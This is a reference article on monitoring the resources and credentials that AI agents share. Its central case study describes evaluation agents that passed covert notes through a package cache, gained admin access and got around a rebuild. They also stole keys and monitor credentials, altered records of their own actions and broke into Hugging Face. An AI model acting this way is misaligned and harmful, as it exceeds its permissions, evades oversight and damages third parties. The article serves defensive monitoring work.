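# Monitoring the resources and permissions that AI agents can reach across shared systems

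## Agents, runs and the things they share

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own actions to complete a task, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's ticket system. Companies use agents to write code, draft reports and answer customers, and a large company may run hundreds each day that share the same storage, passwords and internal services. Monitoring their access means knowing which systems and data they can read or change, under which accounts, and what they do there. This is a branch of access control, the old practice of deciding who may open which file. Agents make access control harder because nobody writes down their actions in advance, and because one agent can leave material in a shared place where another later finds it. OpenAI reported that agents in its internal security tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and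 datasets, in July 2026 after passing notes to one another through a shared package server.

### Agents and runs

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies describe agentic systems as ones that rely on a model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. The attributes they list for an agent include the model, permissions to act and access to tools. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, emphasizes autonomous decisions under limited human supervision. Permissions matter most to a security team, because a model without tools can write a harmful sentence but cannot delete a file.

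*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of agents as a kind of operating system, uses the term "harness" for the program that sits between the model and its tools. The model requests a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output before making its next request. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer.

A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to end, usually in its own container, which is a closed compartment on a computer with its own files and processes. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes the stages of a run in Codex, a programming agent. Codex creates a container and copies in the project's source code. A setup script installs whatever the project needs, with internet access on. Codex then applies the internet settings for the agent, whose access is off by default, and the agent runs commands in a loop, editing code and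 checking its work. At the end it shows an answer and a list of its changes. Claude Code, a rival product, starts each cloud session in a fresh virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*.

One agent can carry out many runs. A company configures the agent once, with an account and a set of tools, and then starts a new run whenever a task arrives.

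### Why separate containers still share things

A container keeps one run's files and processes apart from another's, but it doesn't isolate the servers that both runs contact over the network. A shared resource is any storage, service or account that more than one run can use. Companies keep many of them for ordinary reasons.

Resource use is the easiest of these to measure. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate computer applications, compared closed environments that each ran their own copy of the supporting software with environments that shared one copy. Sharing cut that software's memory use from 13,882 to 3,261 mebibytes. The agents and their browsers needed about 7,000 mebibytes either way, so the saving came from running fewer copies of the same background programs.

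Sharing also saves time. Software today consists largely of packages, ready-made components that programmers download. *Readie* (2026) analysed 6,833 agent sessions and found that agents keep requesting new packages after their first step, because they decide each step only after seeing the result of the last. This makes it hard to install all the packages before a run begins. Many operators therefore keep a package cache, an internal server that stores copies of packages so that runs don't have to download them from the internet. The cache can also improve security. OpenAI used internal package servers in its research environment partly to reduce direct contact with the outside, and a team that removed such a server might have to give every run internet access instead.

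Runs can also share a whole starting state. According to OpenAI, Codex caches a container's state for up to 12 hours, and on business plans everyone with access to an environment shares that cache. Claude Code saves a copy of the disk after the setup script finishes and starts later sessions from it for roughly seven days. The copy includes files that the setup script wrote, so a bad package that the script fetched would be in every new session until the copy expired. Packages that an agent installs during a session do not carry over.

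Agents also save notes for later runs, known as agent memory, so that people don't have to repeat the same instructions in every task. In March 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* that individual subscribers would have agent memory unless they switched it off. Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, stores facts about a project, such as its build commands, and the code-review agent can use what the coding agent records. GitHub confines those facts to the project they came from, checks each against the current code before use, and deletes any that go unused for 28 days.

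Runs also share accounts and secrets managers because it is convenient. A secrets manager is a server that stores passwords and keys and gives them to approved programs. An administrator can set up one account for all coding runs in a few minutes, but giving each run its own account requires software that creates and removes accounts all day.

Automation has shared resources in this way for years without much harm. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in one job on GitHub Actions, the company's service for building and testing code, runs by default in a single trust domain, where any part can reach the others' data and keys. It calls this a feature for fixed scripts, because it gives broad access and good performance. An agent, unlike a script, may not do the same thing each time, so the company's threat model for agents assumes that an agent will try to read and write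 state that it should not.

Stronger separation between agents is possible. According to Microsoft's *Security Overview* for an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems, each agent has its own sandbox (a closed environment for running commands), storage and identity, and its access tokens last for a single tool call. But the agent's memory files persist across sessions, so successive runs of the same agent remain connected.

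*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) shows how much complete separation requires. The benchmark tests whether agents carry a habit of agreeing with the user into what they save, and its results would have been invalid if one test had influenced the next. Each worker therefore started from the same frozen copy, shared no writable profile, memory, skills, cache or runtime logs with any other, and discarded or restored everything after each task. A company could do the same, but its agents would retain nothing from one job to the next.

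### Identities, credentials and permissions

An identity is the name a system uses for a person or a program, such as the user name on an office computer. A credential is something that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or bank card PIN. A permission is a rule that lets an identity perform an action on a resource, for example a rule in a shared calendar that lets an assistant add meetings to a manager's diary. A service account is an identity that belongs to software rather than a person, like the one a backup program uses to copy files every night.

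*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) treats a permission as a pair of one operation and one resource. Reading a file and deleting it are therefore separate permissions, and a token that allows both grants more than an agent needs if its task is only to read the file.

Anyone who holds a credential can act as the identity it proves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share across several agents or protect poorly. Sharing also makes runs harder to tell apart in a server's logs, because 50 runs that use the same credential all appear under the same name.

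Some products hide credentials from the agent. Codex removes stored secrets before the agent starts work. Claude Code sends its GitHub requests through an intermediate server that adds the real token outside the virtual machine. The server also restricts the session to its own projects and lets it push changes only to the current working branch. Hiding a token makes it hard to steal, but without such restrictions, an agent whose requests carry the token can still use all of its permissions.

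In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, a question that has no settled answer.

### An invented company

The worked examples in the rest of this reference use one invented company. Its agents complete 300 runs a day, each in its own container. The examples involve seven of the company's resources: a package cache, a storage bucket (a shared file store), a code host (which stores its source code), a build system (which compiles and tests that code), a secrets manager, a customer database and a support ticket desk.

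| Kind of run | Runs a day | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Read the package cache; read the storage bucket; write to the code host |
| Report-writing | 80 | Read the package cache; write to the storage bucket |
| Support | 20 | Read the package cache; use the ticket desk |

All 300 runs read the package cache with the same credential. The build system executes code that anyone pushes to the code host, and it can read the secrets manager, which holds the credential for the customer database. The company has not given any agent permissions on the build system, the secrets manager or the database.

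### Four questions about access

The question "What access does this agent have?" combines four questions with different answers. Suppose a coding run at the invented company has to fix a failing test. It downloads two packages, corrects the code and pushes the fix to the code host as a new branch, a separate line of changes that awaits review. It never opens the storage bucket.

| Question | Answer for this run | Where to look |
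|---|---|---|
| What did the company grant? | Access to three resources: cache, bucket and code host | Permission settings |
| What can the run reach? | Six resources: those three, and through pushed code the build system, secrets manager and database | Settings of all the connected systems, read together |
| What did it use? | Two resources: cache and code host | Logs |
| What did it leave behind? | One branch on the code host | The contents of the shared resources |

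Agents tend to be granted far more permissions than they use. Parkinson and colleagues describe a programming assistant that needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues (reported problems) in one GitHub project. If its user signs in with an older type of token that covers whole projects, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project that the user can open. They also cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, in which 99.8% held more permissions than they needed. Not all of those workflows were agents, so the figure is evidence of the habits that agents inherit but tells us little about agents themselves.

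An agent's reach is everything it can read or affect, directly or through other systems and agents. It can change even when the agent's own permissions don't. By default, GitHub runs build workflows on its cloud agent's code only after a person with write access approves them because, GitHub says, workflows "can be privileged and have access to sensitive secrets". Owners can turn this protection off. If the invented company introduced the same approval step, its coding runs would keep all their permissions but could no longer reach the database without a person's approval.

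Monitors need records to determine what an agent used, because the agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. The experiments in *Ring-0 by Default* judged each result by the state of the container rather than by what the tools reported. They counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it.

A run can leave behind data and files that remain after people decide whether to accept its work. For example, Copilot's memory can take facts from a proposed change that the project's owners closed without accepting. GitHub relies on checking such facts against the current code to keep them from influencing later work. This is sensible, but the check covers only these remembered facts, and nothing similar happens automatically to a stray file in a storage bucket.

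### What a review of single runs misses

A security team could review each of the 300 runs carefully and still miss an event that spans two of them. On Monday, a report run at the invented company saves a summary to the storage bucket, and the summary contains a wrong instruction about which package a project needs. On Tuesday, a coding run reads the summary, installs that package and pushes code that depends on it. Monday's reviewer sees a report saved in the usual place, and Tuesday's sees a coding run that read a file and pushed a branch, which is routine. Both runs stayed within their permissions, and the summary file connects them.

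Connections of this kind outnumber the runs. In one day, 80 report runs write to the bucket and 200 coding runs read from it, which allows up to 80 × 200 = 16,000 writer-reader pairs. The actual number is smaller because a run can read only files that are already there, but files stay in the bucket overnight, so runs on later days can read them too.

Tracking each run's history more closely is not enough to connect Monday's summary with Tuesday's push. In Parkinson and colleagues' design, a session that has touched untrusted input or sensitive data keeps a label recording this even after it gives up the permission, and any sub-agents inherit the label. The design assumes that the session's memory and caches disappear when it ends, and they acknowledge that its labels cannot follow data that passes to an unrelated identity. Monday's summary passes to such an identity, so a label would not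 follow it. To connect the summary with the push, the company needs a record that names the file, the run that wrote it and every run that read it. The company's package cache cannot supply this record at present because all 300 runs appear there under one name.

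## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: which signals existed and when

Many runs in OpenAI's research environment used a package cache with one shared credential, the same weakness as in the invented company. Between April and July 2026, agents there left one another messages in the cache, took administrator control of it and used it to reach the internet. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. Staff or monitoring tools noticed several of these steps at the time, so the case is useful for judging how much warning the records gave.

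Three accounts cover most of the incident. OpenAI published a technical report with a list of events timed to the minute. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. All times below are in UTC.

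### Why the agents turned to the package cache

The May runs were for training, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards that shape its later behaviour. The July attack came from evaluation runs, which measure what a model can do. These runs used ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

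The evaluation runs had no direct internet access, but they could fetch packages from JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI used as its package cache. When a run lacked something it needed, the cache was one of the few systems it could try.

In many runs, agents had tasks that they probably could not complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI believes that the agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either way, agents with no legitimate way to finish kept testing whatever they could reach, so runs on tasks that no model has ever solved deserve closer monitoring.

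### The events and the responses

The table follows OpenAI's account, except for Hugging Face's response, which comes from Hugging Face's own account. "None reported" means that OpenAI describes no response to that event, though there may have been one.

| Event | Shared resource or permission used | Record or alert that existed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April: first file from an agent in the package cache | Write access to the cache | The write itself | None reported |
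| 12 May: first note to other agents | Shared cache credential | A note in plain text | None reported |
| 26 May: agents reach the internet through the cache | Shared cache, with a flaw in its software | Request records; around this date an internal team saw the board and disallowed internet access | None reported |
| 26 June: agents gain administrator access to the cache | Shared credential, with a second flaw | Two new administrator accounts | None reported until 5 July |
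| 27 June: port sweep inside the research environment | Internal network, reached through the cache | Alert from a security monitoring tool | Staff investigated and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July: cache outage and rebuild | Administrator access and heavy use of the cache | Outage alert; unauthorised account and plugins | OpenAI replaced the cache, revoked credentials and blocked the known flaw |
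| 8 July: new message board | Permission to create folders in the cache | Messages in folder names | None reported |
| 10 July: an agent posts 14 Hugging Face credentials | New board; credentials that users had exposed online | The post, at 09:41 | None reported |
| 11 to 13 July: intrusion at Hugging Face | Exposed and stolen credentials, service accounts, flaws in dataset processing | Hugging Face's security signals and platform logs | Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials |
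| 19 July: attack on OpenAI's own systems | Key material in the cache; cloud permissions | Alert at 12:03 on unusual identity calls | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |

OpenAI gives two starting points. Its narrative begins on 8 May, when an agent whose task depended on blocked Google Drive files tried to reach the internet through the cache, failed, and left a file behind. Its event table lists an earlier event on 20 April, the first known case of agents writing an arbitrary file to the cache. OpenAI does not say what that file contained, and a single file is weak evidence. The better starting date for the message board is 12 May, when an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it.

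### A message board built from ordinary permissions

The runs used the first board without exploiting any vulnerability. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for installing packages, which also let them write notes and read each other's. OpenAI's event table lists it as a "reader" credential. The invented company's runs also have read-only permission for the package cache, so its security team should test whether a run with that permission can leave anything there.

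By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the cache software to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. That day, other agents went through a separate web cache, a service that supplies internet content under central controls. They had found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used them to create a project on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the July attack, but its systems had logged an agent writing to an outside platform with someone else's credential more than six weeks before that attack.

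The board may also have influenced models that were still in training. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) compiled a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. He writes that OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, and that this model could benefit from the notes earlier models had left. Agents running an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed later devised the July board. OpenAI thinks it likely that habits reinforced in training made the idea more obvious to them, in which case deleting the notes did not remove all of the first board's influence.

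### The warnings in May and June

An internal team saw both the message board and the disallowed internet access around 26 May, two weeks after the first note. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

On 26 June, agents obtained administrator access at 20:15 and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to learn which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the cache as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

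OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One plausible reason is that a security evaluation is supposed to produce hostile-looking activity, so a port sweep from ExploitGym could look like a normal part of the test. But the sweep targeted the research network, which was not part of the evaluation. Each agent had been given a practice program to attack.

The responders' finding also did not reach the people who could have acted on it. One team had seen the board in May, and another had described it correctly in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response were still unaware of the board on 5 and 6 July and did not recognize the significance of the messages.

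### A rebuild that left the agents a way back

Heavy agent activity made the cache unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account, unauthorised plugins and changed settings, and concluded that somebody had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the cache offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a new cache running by 01:16 on 6 July. It stopped giving new runs the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) later counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes.

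These measures closed the route by which agents had become administrators, but runs could still leave material in the cache for other runs to find. An agent reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, and a new board existed by that afternoon. This time the agents put their messages in folder names. Willison reports that the access point they used required no login, so withdrawing the shared credential had no effect. Wijk and colleagues add that creating the folders took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

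The agents also left secrets in the cache. On 13 July, they stole the key the cache server uses to sign access tokens. Six days later, in a separate evaluation, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier activity had left where anyone could read it without logging in. They used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI notes that they could create new credentials at any time, so they didn't need to keep a hidden program on the server.

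No agent had to plan this handover, and the runs that stole the key did not have to be active when others used it. After a security team ends a run and closes its accounts, it therefore still has to find and replace any working secrets that the run copied into shared places.

### How long each stage took

Most of the following delays come from subtracting the times in OpenAI's event table. The 13-hour figure is OpenAI's own.

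| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First file, 20 April | Identity alert, 19 July | 90 days |
| First note, 12 May | Identity alert, 19 July | 68 days |
| Staff sighting, around 26 May | Identity alert, 19 July | About 54 days |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Identity alert, 19 July | 22 days |
| Rebuilt cache, 6 July | New message board, 8 July | 63 hours |
| Code execution on one Hugging Face worker, 11 July | Administrative access across several clusters, 12 July | Under 13 hours |
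| Identity alert, 19 July | First steps to stop the runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The 19 July alert is the end point because the response to it uncovered the whole incident. OpenAI had also responded to the outage on 5 July, but evaluations resumed two days later.

Somebody at OpenAI saw the board about 14 days into the 68-day period that began with the first note. Better detection could have brought that sighting forward by two weeks at most, whereas acting on what the internal team saw in May could have prevented nearly everything that happened in the remaining 54 days.

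Hugging Face had far less time than OpenAI. Agents first ran a command on a worker, a machine that processes datasets that users upload, at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July. By early Sunday they had administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines under common management. Staff who checked logs each working morning would have found out on Monday. OpenAI had 68 days, over 120 times as long, which was enough for nine weekly checks of the cache.

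The last delay in the table also let agents gain more access. Between the alert at 12:03 on 19 July and the first steps to stop the runs at 17:37, they read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of a machine that hosted the cache and created another administrator account.

### How investigators reconstructed the attack

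Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1.2 million cache entries from the main July board, which amounted to just over 70,000 separate messages and files because agents had split long files into many pieces. The investigators also received about 1,300 run transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them.

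They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The participants were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Agents that found the board joined in quickly, and over 90% of the 533 active there around the time of the attack participated.

The evidence has gaps. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so METR's figures barely cover the boards of May and June. OpenAI chose the period and supplied the data, and the investigators could not search its systems. The board records came from one area of the cache, which OpenAI estimates held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the cache in that period, but agents also exchanged files on outside services. To test coverage, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked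 for the action that had written each one. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts were also unreliable because agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions.

There was too much material for anyone to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise it. They caught some of these agents' errors and expect that others remain. Their counts are good evidence of the board's scale, but their accounts of individual agents' motives deserve more caution.

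METR and OpenAI also differ on details. OpenAI counts 14 valid Hugging Face credentials in the discovery of 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. OpenAI dates the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates the main board to about 23:00 and describes a smaller one that was active about five hours earlier. They may define the start of the board differently. About seven hours before it posted a message, the agent that started the main board discovered that it could create folders, which would put its first test folders at about 16:00.

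Hugging Face investigated with different records. Its later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered them from its own platform logs and from a sandbox outside its network that the agents had used as a base. It had detected the attack from a combination of security signals, using software that sorts them with a language model. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind it.

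OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies did not compare evidence until 20 July. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's cache server during its investigation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

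### What monitoring could have caught at each date

In hindsight, somebody who knows about the board will see its beginnings in any odd file, but staff in May would have had to pick that file out of a cache that many runs were using. OpenAI nonetheless accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

**20 April to 12 May.** The runs needed the cache only to install packages, so an alert on any file that an agent wrote, rather than a package copy that the server stored, could have caught the April file and the first note. Staff would probably have dismissed the April file as an accident. The note was harder to dismiss because it was addressed to other agents, though the shared credential would have obscured which run wrote it.

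**26 May.** A package cache normally contacts only a few package sources, so an alert on requests to any other address could have caught agents using the cache to reach the internet. Acting on the staff sighting would have required only a way to report it to someone with authority to stop the runs, not a new tool.

**26 and 27 June.** An alert on each new administrator account could have revealed the takeover within minutes. It would have caused few false alarms, because administrators rarely create such accounts. OpenAI instead found the takeover nine days later, while investigating an outage. Of the missed opportunities in this case, this one looks like the easiest to have taken. The port-sweep alert worked on 27 June, and the failure was the decision to let the run continue.

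**6 to 8 July.** At 12:56 on 6 July, the rebuilt cache refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. Anyone monitoring refused requests could have seen, a day before evaluations resumed, that something was still trying to get out. The new board then grew fast enough to show up in a simple count of new folders. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board.

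A spot check of the cache could also have worked. The affected area held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and less than 5% of those outside the message board looked like ordinary package use. Anyone who had opened a few dozen entries at random that week would probably have noticed the unusual use. The proportion of ordinary-looking entries on 8 July is unknown.

Software that searches stored text for credentials could have flagged the post made at 09:41 on 10 July, about 19 hours before an agent first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers. It might have missed other posts, because agents often compressed and encoded the files they shared.

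**11 to 13 July.** Agents posted live Hugging Face production credentials on the board at 05:04 on 11 July, 11 hours before they ran their first command on a worker. The same search for credentials could also have found these in time for OpenAI to warn Hugging Face. On the evening of 12 July, an agent brought a 731-megabyte private file into OpenAI's environment through the cache. By then, an alert on large transfers could only have limited the damage.

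On **19 July**, the alert on identity calls did lead to a full response. If OpenAI had searched the cache for leftover secrets after the thefts of 13 July and replaced the signing key, the agents could not have used that key to regain administrator access.

OpenAI claims that its present monitor, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI judged its own system after it knew what the monitor had to find, and METR's investigation did not cover safeguards. Even if the claim is correct, the warning might have come as late as about 10 July, two months after the first note. It would also have helped only if whoever received the page had stopped the runs, which the on-call staff did not do on 27 June.

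## Listing the agents, their identities and their shared resources

An agent inventory lists the agents that a company runs, the identities they act under and the resources they share. Responders need it because an alert about an account is hard to act on if nobody knows which agent uses the account or who owns it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by national cyber agencies, recommends keeping such a list, in a passage that the identity-software vendor Radiant Logic quotes in *Five Eyes on Agentic AI*. The agencies also want organisations to compare the list regularly with the agents that are running and to refuse access to any agent or key missing from it.

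Asking managers which agents they run is a poor way to start an inventory. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* reports that 82% of organisations had found at least one agent or automated workflow in the past year that their security or IT staff had not known about. Yet 68% believed they had strong visibility, according to the Alliance's survey, which the security vendor Token Security commissioned. Rubrik Zero Labs, a security vendor's research group, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, according to IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen*. The group found that 23% of leaders claimed complete oversight of their agents, but it thought the true figure was lower.

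### Where to look

A security team can build a first inventory in five steps:

1. Export the agents, accounts and connections from each source below, for the same period where the source has dates.
2. Match the entries by account or key identifier, because an agent often has one name in a console and another in a log.
3. Find an owner for each agent and ask what the agent is for.
4. Fill in a record for each agent, then one for each shared resource.
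5. Estimate how many agents are still missing, and search again where the gaps are likely to be.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Admin consoles of agent platforms | Agents that people configured there, and often who created them | Agents on platforms the team does not know about; agents that developers wrote themselves |
| Authentication logs | Accounts and keys that signed in | Agents that did not run in the period; agents using an employee's account; differences between agents that share a credential |
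| Lists of granted app connections | Outside tools that employees allowed into their mail, files or code | Agents that use keys instead; the number of agents behind one connection |
| Code repositories | Agents that developers wrote, with their tools and sometimes their keys | Agents that employees built without code; whether the code is in use |
| Cloud accounts | Service accounts, containers and programs the company hosts | Agents on a vendor's servers or an employee's laptop; agents inside an approved program |

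A company usually has more than one console to check. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* reports that Nudge Security, which sells software for finding AI tools, found agents on 15 platforms among its customers. More than half of the customers with agents had them on at least two platforms. Organisations with any agents had a median of seven, and about 44% of them had more than ten.

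Nudge took these figures from anonymised records of its customers' systems. Nudge Security (2026) described the same method for an earlier edition of the report and contrasted it with surveys, in which managers can be overconfident. However, the figures still come from a vendor and cover only its own customers, who may differ from other companies. The median also leaves out organisations with no agents, and a tool can count only the agents it detects. The median of seven is therefore a weak guide to how many agents a particular company should expect to find.

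Some platforms also lack a public programming interface that security software can use to fetch a list of agents. Nudge, which has a commercial interest in describing this gap, names nine such products, including Zapier Agents and Atlassian Rovo, in Help Net Security's *Nudge Security adds browser-based discovery for shadow AI agents* (2026). Its browser extension records an agent when an employee views, lists or creates it, but misses any agent that nobody opens in a browser. A small company may only need an administrator to sign in to each platform once a month and copy the list by hand.

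App connections need a separate check because network monitoring doesn't detect most of their traffic. An employee creates a connection by clicking "allow" when an AI tool requests access to a mailbox or a set of files. Data then passes directly between the two cloud services without crossing the company's network.

The team can search the code repositories for agent configuration files, stored keys and libraries that call language models. The search has to include old projects. *Shadow Agents* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, points out that three added lines can turn an existing program into an agent, and that reviewers would probably not notice because they look for bugs. The program's network traffic still looks normal because the company has already approved it.

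Many companies send requests to language models through a gateway, an intermediate server that records and controls them. The gateway's records are useful but incomplete. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) describes finding agents and other applications at the monitoring company Datadog that contacted providers such as OpenAI directly. An inventory based on the gateway alone would have missed them.

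### What to record about each agent

The table fills in the record for one coding agent at the invented company.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Lead of the payments software team | Answers questions and approves removal |
| Purpose | Fix failing tests in the payments project | Helps responders judge whether an action was normal |
| Identity | Service account for coding agents | Connects the agent with log entries |
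| Credentials | Shared key for the package cache; code-host token that expires in 30 days | Shows what to replace after a theft |
| Tools | Command line; code-host connector | Shows which actions the agent can attempt |
| Shared resources | Package cache, storage bucket, code host | Links the agent to the resource records |
| Trigger | A failed test | Shows who or what can start a run |
| Last run | 6 October 2026 | Reveals dormant agents |
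| Expiry date | 31 December 2026 | Forces the owner to renew or remove the agent |

The credentials field should contain each credential's name, storage location and expiry date. It should never contain the secret itself, because anyone who stole the inventory could then use the credentials.

A trigger is the condition that starts an agent, such as a schedule, an incoming email or a request to a web address. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies note that some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task. A sub-agent may exist for only a few minutes, too briefly for anyone to write a record of it, so the parent agent's record should state whether the parent can create sub-agents and which credentials they receive.

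Levine and colleagues would add the exact version of the model and the origin of every component. Their example is LiteLLM, a program that passes requests between applications and model providers. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it. A company that had listed only its models could not have used the list to find which applications depended on LiteLLM. These extra fields are worth recording if software can fill them in, but people are unlikely to keep version numbers current by hand.

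### What to record about each shared resource

Each shared resource needs a record of its own.

| Resource | Owner | Who can write | Who can read | What survives a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package cache | Platform team | The cache's own software; agents, if a test shows that they can | All runs, with one credential | Stored packages and anything else a run manages to leave |
| Storage bucket | Data team | Report-writing runs | Coding runs | Every file, until somebody deletes it |
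| Code host | Engineering | Coding runs and developers | Coding runs, developers and the build system | Branches and proposed changes |
| Ticket desk | Support team | Support runs, staff and customers | Support runs and staff | Tickets, replies and attachments |

The entries under "who can write" should come from a test as well as from the settings, since OpenAI's agents could write to its package cache with a "reader" credential. A tester can start a run with the normal permissions, try to save a file or create a folder, and check whether a second run can find it. The same test also shows what survives a run.

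The build system, secrets manager and customer database also need records, because coding runs can reach them indirectly.

### Agents that use an employee's credentials

Some platforms give an agent its own account, but agents often use the connection or key of the employee who built them. An agent that a sales manager builds this way in a customer-records system can reach whatever the manager can. Security software on the company's laptops doesn't detect the agent because it runs on the vendor's servers, and the company's sign-in system doesn't list it because it has no account of its own. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

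The best places to find these agents are the platform's own console and the list of app connections. The security team can send each employee a list of the connections in their name and ask which ones an agent uses. This is easier to answer than a general question about AI use, and the list reminds people of tools they tried once and forgot.

Until the agent has its own credential, the record should name the employee under "identity" and state that a person and an agent share the account. If an alert later concerns that account, responders will know to check which of the two acted. Levine and colleagues recommend keeping three names for each action: whoever started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving system recognised. A borrowed account supplies only the last of these, so the lasting remedy is to give the agent its own credential.

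### Agents inside purchased software

Vendors add agents to products a company already owns, sometimes switched on by default. BRG's *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026), a consultancy's summary of an interview, lists such default features among the ways agents gain unnoticed access to sensitive data. A company can't find these agents by looking for their creators, because no employee built them.

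For each product on the company's list of purchased software, the team should ask the vendor whether it contains an agent, whether the agent is on by default, whose permissions the agent uses, and whether customers can export its logs. The inventory should list the person at the company who manages the product as the agent's owner, because the vendor cannot decide whether the company still needs the agent.

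The record also has to include who holds the credential. In the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025, attackers stole access tokens that customers had granted to Drift's AI chat tool and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' accounts on Salesforce, a customer-records service. A customer that had recorded its Drift connection would have known which access to withdraw when it learned of the theft.

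### Dormant agents

A dormant agent no longer runs, but its credentials still work. In the largest measurement, Arrakis Security, which sells protection for agents, examined thousands of them in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180 days, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. Nineteen percent used non-expiring keys or tokens stored in their configurations.

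Arrakis, like Nudge, is a vendor reporting on its own customers. It measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run, which counts some working agents as idle. An agent that prepares a quarterly report runs about every 91 days, so it would be past the 60-day mark about a third of the time. The 180-day figure, 44% of enabled agents, is better evidence of abandonment because a quarterly schedule cannot explain it.

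About a quarter of the dormant agents would start on an unsigned request from outside the organisation and had no way to check who sent it. In some cases, anyone who knew the web address could start the agent, which would then run with all its stored credentials. A dormant agent with such a trigger needs attention more urgently than one that only an administrator can start.

Whether an agent counts as dormant should depend on its schedule. If a daily agent has not run for two weeks, its owner should be asked about it, but a gap of that length is normal for a quarterly agent. Agents without a schedule can have a fixed limit, such as 60 days.

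Only 21% of respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring agents. Administrators can retire an agent by switching off its trigger, revoking its credentials, waiting long enough to see whether anything breaks, and then deleting it. If they delete the agent first, they may lose the list of its credentials while the credentials still work. App connections need particular care because they last until somebody revokes them.

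### Estimating how many agents are missing

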